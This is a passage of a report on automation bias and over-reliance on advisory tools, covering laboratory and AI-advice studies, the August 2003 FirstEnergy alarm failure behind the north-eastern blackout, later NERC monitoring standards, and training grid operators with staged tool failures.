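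Neither message led people to choose significantly more of the right applicants. One reason may be that every group already chose more than four of the five correctly, which left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that people did their extra checking for the second job in the chatbot transcripts, which did not reveal the dashboard's errors. People who had read about errors still rated their own decisions 0.62 standard deviations higher than the control group rated theirs.

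Across the whole sample, people who looked at more of the background pages made better decisions. As in the first Berlin experiment, this does not establish that making people check more would help. Here, a warning made people check more but did not measurably improve their decisions.

### Lessons about chatbots

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read a short general introduction. All 36 then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematical puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

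The students who had the lesson accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, against 55.9 per cent in the control group. The difference (0.25 standard deviations) was not significant, but with so few students, the experiment needed an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The lesson did significantly increase the share of correct answers that students rejected, from 19.1 to 36.8 per cent (0.78 standard deviations). Across correct and wrong answers together, students made the right choice about 57 per cent of the time with the lesson and 62 per cent without it.

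The puzzles may have been too hard for scepticism to be useful. When students rejected a wrong answer, they had to pick another from four options, and they picked a wrong one in 47 of 69 cases (68 per cent), hardly better than the 75 per cent expected from guessing. In the tissue task, by contrast, people could classify almost every image correctly on their own, and Vicente and Matute found no sign in their first experiment that information about accuracy made people reject good advice. A warning is most likely to be enough when people can readily tell good advice from bad and only need a reason to check it; otherwise, it may just make them accept less of both.

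Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice.

Much longer training does not make people immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors registered in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

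Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases for doctors given the flawed recommendations and 90.5 per cent for the others. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where the researchers had put them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

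The training may still have helped, since both groups had taken it and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation could still score lower than one who was given the correct diagnosis.

### Meeting an error, recognising it and practising the check

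Unlike a warning, failures in training can let a person meet an error, find out that it was one, and practise the check that exposes it. The table shows how far each intervention provided these experiences before the test.

| Intervention | Met an error | Found out that it was one | Practised the check | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: misses in training | Yes | Yes, through feedback | Yes | All three together |
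| Manzey and colleagues: early wrong diagnosis | Yes | Probably, since the warning light showed whether the repair had worked | Yes, in both groups | Meeting an error and finding out |
| Skitka and colleagues: lesson on automation bias | None described | No | No special practice | Instruction |
| Vicente and Matute: warning | No | No | Yes, in all groups, without the AI | Warning |
| Kupfer and colleagues: warning | No | No | No | Warning with an instruction to check |
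| Trial with physicians: 20-hour course | Not described | Not described | Not described | Nothing about the course, which everyone took |
| Puppart and Aru: short lesson | Only in screenshots | Yes, for those examples | No | Lesson |

The Berlin experiment with one early wrong diagnosis comes closest to separating these features. Both groups had the same warning and practice, so the later difference in checking must come mainly from meeting the error and discovering it. No experiment here separates the effect of meeting an error from the effect of discovering it. In the tissue task, people who met ten errors without feedback did not become more careful. This suggests that discovery matters, but the task had no comparison group that received feedback on the AI's errors.

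Being able to check an AI's answers is evidently not enough to stop people from following its errors. In the tissue task, people without the AI were almost always right, yet people who had it followed about a third of its wrong labels despite being warned. Practice may still be necessary, as the students struggling with the puzzles suggest. To separate the effects of feedback and practice, researchers could show every trainee the same wrong diagnoses, tell only half of them which ones were wrong, and give half of each group practice in the relevant check. For ordinary work, Kupfer and colleagues similarly suggest building deliberate errors into a system and pointing them out when users overlook them.

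None of the studies of warnings and lessons involved continuous supervision of a plant. The flight task came closest because students had to watch gauges while doing something else. But each flight lasted only a few minutes, and a gauge that nobody reset returned to a safe value after ten seconds, whereas an unnoticed fault in AutoCAMS continues to disturb the cabin air. In the studies with tissue images, job applicants, puzzles and medical cases, the AI gave advice on every decision, so those studies could not test whether a warning helps an operator notice a fault when no alarm sounds.

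## Grid control-room advisories and the alarm failure of August 2003

An AutoCAMS operator has one aid, but a grid operator depends on a chain of programs, each of which uses the results of the one before. These programs form the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that grid operators use to monitor, analyse and control the transmission network. The EMS gives operators advisories (alarms, warnings and recommended actions), and the operators decide what to do.

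On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the operators' knowledge. Less than two hours later, a blackout spread across the region. According to The Register (2004), it cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada.

### How measurements become advice

Telemetry equipment at substations and power plants measures voltages and power flows, records whether each breaker (a large switch) is open or closed, and sends the data to the control centre every few seconds or minutes.

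The alarm program checks these data for changes that need attention. It raises a status alarm when, for example, a breaker opens unexpectedly, and a limit alarm when a voltage or flow leaves its permitted range. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators need alarms to know where to look because nobody could watch everything on a power system at once.

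Meters cover only part of the network, and their readings disagree slightly. A state estimator therefore combines them with a mathematical model of the network to produce a best-fit picture of the whole. In the standard method, it looks for the set of voltages *x* that minimises

J(*x*) = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / *σ*ᵢ²

where *z*ᵢ is a meter's reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that meter should read if the voltages are *x*, and *σ*ᵢ is its typical error. Accurate meters therefore count for more. Suppose two meters on the same line read 100 and 104 megawatts (MW), and losses along the line are negligible. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 102 MW. If the second one's typical error is twice as large, the best estimate is 100.8 MW.

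The model also has to show correctly which lines are in service. If a line has failed but the model still shows it in service, there may be no set of voltages that fits the readings. The estimator then finds either no solution or one with a large error.

Contingency analysis starts from this estimate, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time, and calculates what would overload. If two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW and are each carrying 60 MW, every reading is normal, but losing either line would put 120 MW on the other. Operators have to keep the grid able to survive any single such loss. In 2003, the rules of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gave them at most 30 minutes to restore that margin.

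Finally, some tools recommend a remedy or help operators find one. These remedies include changing power plant output, cutting power trades between regions and, as a last resort, disconnecting customers.

Each function can fail to produce an output or produce a wrong one.

| Function | No output when operators need one | Wrong output | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | A link fails and the screen keeps the last value | A sensor is faulty | The reading at the other end of the line, or a call to the substation |
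| Alarms | The program stalls | A bad reading or a wrongly set limit triggers an alarm | Live readings and breaker positions, or a wall map of the network |
| State estimation | The program finds no solution | The solution looks plausible but rests on a wrong model | Raw measurements, or a neighbour's estimate |
| Contingency analysis | There is no estimate to start from, or the list omits the failure that matters | The calculation starts from an outdated network | A separate calculation, such as a neighbour's |
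| Recommended action | The tool finds no remedy among the options it considers | The action would barely reduce the overload | A simulation beforehand, or the measured flow afterwards |

Contingency analysis is the hardest to check by eye, because no meter shows how much power a line would carry after a failure that has not happened. A check also helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. At FirstEnergy, the readings on the operators' screens generally remained valid after the alarm program stopped, but many of the control room's paper charts ran on the same servers as the alarms and froze when those servers failed.

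### The afternoon of 14 August

The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. But at 12:15 its state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large error, because its model had not been updated to show that a line in Indiana was out of service. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the problem and had good results by 13:07, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

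Someone noticed the problem at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because its model still showed the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio as in service. The line had tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:02. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, so he spent another 20 minutes trying to get a solution from a model with the wrong line status. MISO then checked with PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and corrected the model. It had a contingency analysis at 15:41 and full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrolled part of the blackout began.

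FirstEnergy received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program had apparently stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. The computers paged the company's IT staff after each failure, but the staff did not tell the control room. They had restarted the main server by 15:08, and their diagnostics showed that every process was running. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether the alarms were working.

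Three major lines then touched overgrown trees, tripped and stayed out of service: Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. None was loaded beyond its emergency rating, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators had many signs that something was wrong, several of them from American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that shared the Star–South Canton line.

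| Time | Contrary sign | How FirstEnergy handled it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19–14:25 | Callers discussed the failure of three remote EMS terminals | Nobody connected it with the alarms |
| 14:32 | AEP called to say that Star–South Canton had tripped at 14:27 and reconnected | Operators had seen no sign of it; they discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it |
| 14:54–15:08 | Charts froze, and screens that normally refreshed within 3 seconds may have taken up to 59 | Investigators found no sign that anyone reported the frozen charts, though a recorded conversation mentions "flatlining" |
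| 15:19 | AEP called again, with confirmation from the site | The operator replied that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another control centre reported voltage spikes or triggered fault recorders | Operators began to suspect a problem, but on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO warned of an overload if Hanna–Juniper failed, not knowing that it already had | FirstEnergy later said that the call led it to discover the loss of Harding–Chamberlin; investigators found no record of this |
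| 15:42 | An operator noticed that callers were reporting trips and his event list was not updating | He told the IT staff |
| 15:45 | AEP reported that Star–South Canton had tripped and stayed out | Operators recognised that the breakers were open |
| 15:56 | PJM reported an emergency overload on the Sammis–Star line | Operators could not confirm it and thought that AEP had lost major equipment |

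FirstEnergy's operators worked without alarms for 88 minutes before one of them reported the problem. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, by about 15:46 only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. Nobody tried to disconnect the load. The Sammis–Star line tripped just before 16:06, and failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

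At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power trades to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line was out of service. Investigators later found that the cut would have had little effect because Star–South Canton was mainly carrying power to local customers. Software that could have shown this was available all afternoon.

### What resembled a miss and what did not

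When the three lines tripped, FirstEnergy's operators were in much the same position as an AutoCAMS operator whose aid misses a fault. No alarm sounded, but they could have found evidence of the faults by looking in the right place. They relied on the absence of alarms, in the sense of reliance used for the plant experiments, and even used it to dismiss true reports.

The aid in the plant experiments missed single faults and then worked again, whereas FirstEnergy's alarm program missed everything after 14:14. A lasting failure should be easier to notice, because a long silence is suspicious. If alarms normally arrived at random about once every ten minutes, a gap as long as the 51 minutes between the last alarm and the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line would occur by chance only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The real rate at FirstEnergy may have been different, but an operator who knew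 it could have judged the silence in the same way.

AutoCAMS trainees have to find the evidence of a missed fault themselves, whereas FirstEnergy's operators repeatedly received it by phone from other people. AEP first called 33 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin was lost, but the call was harder to interpret than it looks in hindsight. Star–South Canton had reconnected by then, so an operator who looked up its breakers would probably have found them closed, as they should be. The clue was that a trip confirmed by a neighbouring utility had left no alarm or log entry, and to use it the operator had to question the alarm system as well as check the line.

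AEP also came to doubt its own correct information. A minute after its second call, it dismissed the fault records from its substation as a "fluke".

It is also unclear how much the operators should have been checking. An AutoCAMS operator watches five subsystems, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had numerous screens, many nested inside others, and no map board like those other control rooms used to show the whole network. Without alarms, they would have had to scan the screens manually and continuously. They might have done this if they had known the alarms had failed, but it would be harsh to call them complacent for not doing it on an ordinary afternoon. Their response to AEP's calls is better evidence of over-reliance, because by then they had a specific reason to look.

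FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, and one employee said this was not unusual, yet the August 2003 failure still went unnoticed. This complicates the idea that experiencing failures makes people watchful, although the published account does not establish whether the operators on duty had experienced the earlier failures, or how anyone had discovered them. FirstEnergy also said that the program had never failed in this way before. The operators had no simulator training and no formal preparation for emergencies, and the investigators listed infrequent practice in recognising bad data among the reasons staff did not share what they knew.

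Most of MISO's difficulties were not misses in the experimental sense. After 14:40 its staff knew that the estimator was not solving, so they were more like operators whose aid has visibly stopped helping. The period before 14:40 is closer to a miss, because the analyst believed he had restored the system. MISO's monitoring tool for key groups of lines did fail without staff noticing. It still treated Harding–Chamberlin as in service, so it did not warn that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. MISO had received data showing that Harding–Chamberlin's breakers had opened, but its software displayed the openings as breaker changes rather than as a lost line, and its staff discovered the loss only that evening.

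The blackout is a poor measure of the effect of complacency alone, because it also depended on overgrown trees, inadequate planning studies and a coordinator with a limited view of the grid. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations.

### Making the alarm system report its own failure

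An energy management system can warn operators when its alarm program fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. NERC later required one. When NERC proposed the standard, TOP-010-1, to its regulator, the reports it listed as considered included the report on the 2003 blackout, a 2008 report on operators' tools and one on a 2011 outage in the Southwest. The corrected version, TOP-010-1(i), took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout.

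Three of its requirements relate directly to the events of 2003. Transmission operators must have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data, showing that quality to control-room operators and dealing with problems. They must do the same for the analysis they use to assess the grid. For a state estimator, the quality criteria might include whether it found a solution and how far that solution differs from the measurements. They must also have a monitor that notifies control-room operators when the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*, covers reliability coordinators, the role MISO had.

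The last requirement addresses a problem from 14 August, when the computers sent warnings about the servers to the IT staff rather than the control-room operators. NERC's guidance on TOP-010-1 also recommends designing the monitor so that it keeps working when the alarm processor stalls.

How the monitor tests the alarm program matters just as much. A common method is a "heartbeat", a signal that the program sends at regular intervals. If the signal stops, the monitor gives a warning. This could miss a failure like FirstEnergy's if the signal came from a part of the program that was still running. The diagnostics at 15:08 similarly found every process running while the alarms were frozen. A stronger test is to feed in an artificial event every few minutes and check that an alarm reaches the operator's screen.

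Quality indicators can show only that a state estimate fits the measurements badly. An estimate can fit well and still lead to a misleading contingency analysis if the analysis tests too few possible failures. Before the blackout, AEP's and PJM's analyses did not cover enough of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload on the Star–South Canton line.

### How often EMS functions fail now

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reportable energy management system failures in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. In another 10, they lost state estimation or contingency analysis. None of the 42 led to a loss of power lines, generation or supply to customers.

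From 2020 to 2024, the average EMS failure lasted 77 minutes, and NERC puts the availability of EMS functions at 99.992 per cent. If that is an average across control centres, a typical centre was without some function for about 42 minutes a year, or one failure of average length every 22 months. If five crews shared the shifts equally, each would be on duty for a failure about once every nine years. Operators therefore get little practice with these failures at work, and even less with any particular kind.

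The figures cover failures that somebody detected and reported. They cannot include a plausible but wrong estimate that nobody questioned.

Software problems were the most common cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. In 2024, some operators working from one control centre lost both monitoring and control when their connection to the EMS at another centre failed. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a case in which maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall, and data then remained blocked even though the secure connection was active. In another case, two communication servers both took over as primary and their databases fell out of sync, so staff had to restart the EMS from cold. Automatic switching to backup equipment remains a weak point, and NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a further lesson about one such event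 in June 2026.

Cases of lost state estimation and contingency analysis rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, mainly because of the modelling of neighbouring networks. Many companies have extended their models beyond their own territory, which should help them foresee the kind of problems that AEP and PJM missed. But a larger model has more data points that can be wrong, and outdated data on a single line was enough to stop MISO's estimator in 2003.

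More recent figures for Texas are encouraging, though the numbers are small. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the region, reports five losses of situational awareness in 2025, down from eight in 2024. The rate at which state estimators found a solution was stable.

### Machine learning and other new advisory tools

Texas RE classified artificial intelligence as a moderate risk to the grid in its 2024 assessment, but also saw promising uses for it. How easily an operator can check a new tool depends mostly on the kind of advice it gives.

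Forecasting is an established use of machine learning in grid control rooms. Britain's system operator, NESO, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. Forecast errors become apparent over time, but not always through direct measurement, because much of Britain's solar power comes from small installations that the control room does not meter live. Operators therefore have to compare the forecast with another estimate or with an unexpected change in demand.

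Other tools work with text. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator planned to try Genie, generative AI software that would help engineers deal with reports of equipment outages. An engineer who doubts its summary of a report can read the original. Noticing that the software has left out a relevant report is much harder, because the engineer would have to search the reports it did not mention.

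Recommended switching actions are closest to the advice in AutoCAMS. TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, has developed GridOptions, a tool that proposes ways of reconnecting substations to relieve congestion expected the next day. Operators can test a proposal with ordinary power-flow and contingency calculations before they carry it out, which should reveal whether it would overload a line. But if the tool and the calculations use the same network model, and that model lists a failed line as in service, both can be wrong in the same way. The operator would then have to compare the model with live breaker positions or call the neighbouring control room.

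## How far the results apply to grid operators

The plant experiments tested students for a few hours on a simulator that none of them would ever use at work. No known experiment has exposed some grid operators, but not others, to staged failures of an advisory tool and then compared how carefully both groups checked it months later. But several research groups have studied how operators or power engineers use AI advice.

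### Studies of AI advice in grid control rooms

AI tools that recommend actions are still rare in control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls their use by transmission operators "still in its infancy" and names TenneT's GridOptions as one of the first such tools.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, evaluated GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. The average trust score was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. Three operators then did a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them.

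The recordings show a fairly careful routine. The operators looked at the congestion expected if they did nothing, and opened a table showing how heavily each part of the grid would be loaded. They then compared the strategies the tool proposed and opened the same kind of table for the best one. Sometimes they skipped the last step, viewing a drawing of the substation with the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time, but the drawing is where an operator would notice an unexpected action.

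The evaluation provides little evidence about complacency because it included no poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues point this out and suggest testing whether operators can detect such advice. The conditions also made it easy to check the advice. The three operators rated their workload at practically zero, whereas complacency in the laboratory depended on competing tasks. Real shifts may be getting busier. In a Swedish thesis on control-room work, based on interviews and questionnaires, Svensson reports that a more volatile power system has shifted operators' tasks from monitoring to action.

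GridOptions also advises differently from the aid in AutoCAMS, offering several strategies with evidence for and against each. Its developers expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is plausible because an operator has to look at the figures to choose between strategies. But comparing strategies will not expose a fault in the network model that all of them share.

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud in two sessions. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but an uncertain forecast, while in real time the problem is clear but urgent. For a sudden outage, the researchers propose that the operator narrow the problem and let the AI calculate a remedy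 in under five minutes. The operator may then have to choose between checking thoroughly and responding promptly. The published work describes requirements and designs but does not test how operators respond to wrong advice.

The opposite problem appeared in a test in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the test of ACAT, a prototype that recommends actions when contingency analysis predicts an overload. The only participant, a research engineer who had worked for several utilities, solved the same scenarios with and without ACAT over parts of three days.

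He often disregarded its recommendations, and his performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In five of six scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the operating procedures. He had some reason to, since it identified equipment by bus number instead of the substation names that operators know, and some of its recommendations departed from normal practice. More automation failures in training would be a poor remedy for someone like him. However, one person's reaction to an early prototype is weak evidence about how operators would treat a mature tool.

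By 2006, in response to the 2003 blackout, the same laboratory had developed a course close to this kind of training. It used a dispatcher training simulator, which imitates a grid and its control-room software. Instructors could insert plausible false data, and researchers could compare how operators handled conflicting information before and after the course. No results of such a comparison have been found. The course shows that instructors can stage these failures on a grid simulator, but not that doing so changes what operators check afterwards.

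Researchers now have better tools for a direct test. The European project AI4REALNET has developed an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The plan includes software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is freely available. Researchers could therefore add deliberate faults to AINETUS instead of building their own assistant.

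### Experience on the job

Professionals know their system far better than the Berlin students knew theirs, and their mistakes have real consequences. Better knowledge probably helps, since the more thoroughly prepared students had a lower error rate. But years of work also produce habits that can't form in a four-hour session.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied such habits among 21 British railway signallers. Each had at least five years' experience with a system that sets train routes automatically. Signallers can let it run, or set a route themselves before it does. An observer sat with each man for 90 minutes and noted what he was doing every five seconds.

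On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time purely monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as talking or reading a newspaper. Individuals varied widely, even at the same desk at the same time of day. Monitoring took up 16 per cent of one observation and 73 per cent of another. Yet after years with reliable automation, all of them still monitored it regularly, and nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes.

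Balfe and colleagues also compared signallers who intervened often with those who seldom did. Those who seldom intervened agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' answers differed on only one of six questions about the system's reliability and competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real, safety-critical systems.

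That conclusion goes rather far. All the signallers used the same system, so its actual reliability could hardly explain why some intervened more than others. A laboratory experimenter, by contrast, can give one group an aid that is always right and another an aid that often fails. The samples were also tiny, with eight signallers in one group and five in the other. The researchers made 57 comparisons (19 statements for each of three activities), of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but relying on any single comparison would be risky.

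A signaller who seldom intervenes is not necessarily complacent. The signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal running but doubted that it coped with disruption, so they seem to have learned where it was weak. People can learn this on the job when the weaknesses show up often, but they learn much less about an alarm program that stalls once in several years.

For grid operators, this suggests that training should show that a tool can fail and explain why. An operator who knows that contingency analysis starts from a list of lines in service can work out what happens when the list is wrong. But understanding a tool might also encourage people to relax. Signallers who spent more time on other things found the system easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. The researchers measured understanding but did not try to increase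 it, so they could not tell whether teaching it would change behaviour.

### Night shifts

Grid operators work nights, so they may be tired when they use an aid. When the Berlin group tested the effect of fatigue with AutoCAMS, tired participants relied on the aid less, contrary to what might be expected.

Thirty-two engineering students each worked two sessions, one week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The other ran from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students had the day session first. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session, then gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second, so half the students saw the error in the day session and the rest in the night session.

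At night, students opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to check the correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent by day. They also took longer to accept a diagnosis, 22.7 seconds compared with 19.6. Of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis at night, one followed it, compared with seven of the 16 given it by day. Chance would produce a difference that large about 4 per cent of the time.

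The students seem to have known they were tired and compensated for it, but this took more effort and slowed their responses to the communication icon. Those who used the most automated aid also had more difficulty at night once they had to work without it.

This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that tiredness doesn't automatically make people more complacent. But one sleepless night in a laboratory differs from a run of night shifts in a quiet control room, where nobody is obviously testing the operator. The researchers suspected that tired people might check more only when their overall workload is fairly low. None of the students had seen the aid fail before, so the experiment also couldn't show whether training with failures works as well on a tired operator.

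The day session is also relevant to long experience. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. When it appeared, after at least 36 correct diagnoses, they opened only 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught it opened all of them. Despite the high average scores in Berlin, a minority may therefore start checking less within hours. If that decline continues over months at work, these operators most need a reminder, though seven students are too few to show how common the pattern is.

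### Displays, crews and disputed errors

Perhaps people neglect the readings in AutoCAMS only because they have to click to see them. In contrast, the simulated chemical plant in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) always displayed its readings and highlighted any that went out of range. Sixteen employees at Idaho National Laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators, each spent about ten hours with the simulation. Sometimes they ran the plant by hand, and sometimes automation did some or all of the work.

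| How the plant ran | Seconds out of range in the minute after a routine change | Seconds out of range after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Automation suggested actions | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Participant chose which parts to automate | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

So automation helped in normal running but made faults worse, even though participants could see readings without clicking. Inattention may explain only part of this. Participants had to switch an automatic pump to manual before they could correct the flow, which took time however alert they were. When the researchers paused the simulation to ask about recent events, participants scored almost the same with full automation (5.73 out of 6) as under manual control (5.81).

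Participants also got better at handling faults, with time out of range falling from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth. Experience with failures or practice alone could explain this, since every group in the study by Le Blanc and colleagues encountered faults. The trade-off may be weaker among professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the expected drawbacks of higher automation in their studies of nuclear control rooms.

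Grid displays fall somewhere between the two simulators. An overview of the network may be visible all day, but GridOptions users have to open a table to see predicted loads. So the hidden readings in AutoCAMS are less artificial than they seem, at least for checking recommendations. For faults that raise no alarm, a good overview display should make the operator's task easier than it was in Berlin. Even then, operators may still miss a visible number, as did the students who looked at critical readings without taking them in.

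Several people usually handle a switching recommendation, and each of them might spot a mistake. Koster and colleagues describe operators arranging a plan with others in the control room, at substations and at other companies. Suppose one operator has a 60 per cent chance of catching a wrong recommendation. If a colleague checks it independently and equally well, the chance that the mistake goes unnoticed falls from 40 to 16 per cent. It stays at 40 per cent if the colleague skips the check, assuming that somebody has already done it.

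Research gives little indication of whether control-room crews would make fewer errors than operators working alone. In the flight experiment, pairs of students did not make significantly fewer errors than individuals, but the students were new to the work. The grid studies didn't compare crews with individuals. TenneT's operators used GridOptions one at a time, and the engineer who tested ACAT played three control-room roles by himself. Training a whole crew together seems sensible, since its members could agree who checks what, but none of these experiments tested it.

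The largest difference may be the kind of error. In AutoCAMS, the readings and the warning light plainly showed when the aid was wrong. But a grid problem can have many acceptable solutions, so Wenskovitch and colleagues had no single right answer to score their participant against and looked at how long he took and how many actions he needed. A grid tool's recommendation might be safe but expensive, or reasonable when the tool made it but useless after the wind changed.

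It is harder for grid operators to learn from experience when a tool's errors are not obvious. If a poor recommendation keeps every line within its limits, nobody may find out that a better one existed. An operator who does notice may blame the forecast instead of the tool. Training failures should therefore be errors that everyone can recognise afterwards, such as a recommendation based on a line that was out of service. It is unknown whether practice with clear errors also helps with debatable ones.

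### When an advisory is wrong once in a thousand uses

The Berlin experiment measured the effect of an earlier failure over at most 20 consecutive correct diagnoses. If an advisory is wrong once in 1,000 uses, an operator will see an average of about 999 correct ones between errors, so the experiment covered about 2 per cent of that gap.

The students showed no measurable decline in checking over those 20 diagnoses, but this does not show how long the effect of a failure would last. Suppose the effect halves with every 100 correct diagnoses. After 20, 87 per cent of it would remain, and an experiment of that size could easily miss the change. After 999, only about 0.1 per cent would remain. If the effect instead took 1,000 diagnoses to halve, 99 per cent would remain after 20 and half after 999. Both rates are invented, but the Berlin results are consistent with either.

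The time it takes to reach 1,000 uses depends on the tool. US transmission operators have to assess their grid's state at least every 30 minutes, so a control centre makes 1,000 assessments within about three weeks. An advisory for the next day's congestion might be used once a day, so 1,000 uses would take 2.7 years. If eight operators shared that work equally, each would see a wrong recommendation about once every 22 years, and some would retire without seeing one.

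Is it still worth checking something so reliable? The rough calculation for AutoCAMS assumed that checks always reveal errors. If they sometimes miss them, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the advisory is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, *L* is the loss that catching an error avoids, and *c* is the cost of checking. The table uses purely illustrative numbers. A check costs $4 of an operator's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error costs $50,000.

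| How often the advisory is wrong | Correct advisories per error | Average saving from one check | Smallest loss that justifies a $4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 | $2,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | $400 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | $40 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | $4 | $50,000 |

With these numbers, checking an advisory that is wrong once in 1,000 uses saves ten times what it costs. At one error in 10,000, checking only breaks even. Checking even a very reliable tool would make sense where an error could contribute to a blackout, because *L* would be far larger, but it might not for an advisory about a minor voltage adjustment.

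The quality of the check matters as much as the reliability of the tool. If an operator tests a recommendation with software that uses the same faulty network model as the tool, the check might catch only 5 per cent of errors. At one error in 1,000 uses, it would save $2.50 and cost $4. An operator should replace that check with an independent one.

The downside of a check is harder to estimate than the table suggests. Taking two minutes to check does little harm on a quiet night, but during an emergency it might delay the action that prevents an overload. A sensible control-room rule would therefore depend on the situation and the type of advisory, unlike the Berlin standard of checking everything.

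Training should not exaggerate how often the tool fails, because operators would soon learn otherwise at work. It could instead tell them the real error rate, show them how serious an error can be, and have them practise a check that would catch it. This would be more honest, and its effect would probably last longer.

### An exercise for a dispatcher training simulator

Many control centres already have what they need to stage automation failures. Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote a requirement that US transmission operators with certain critical responsibilities give their staff emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. One of these sessions could include an exercise in which the automation fails.

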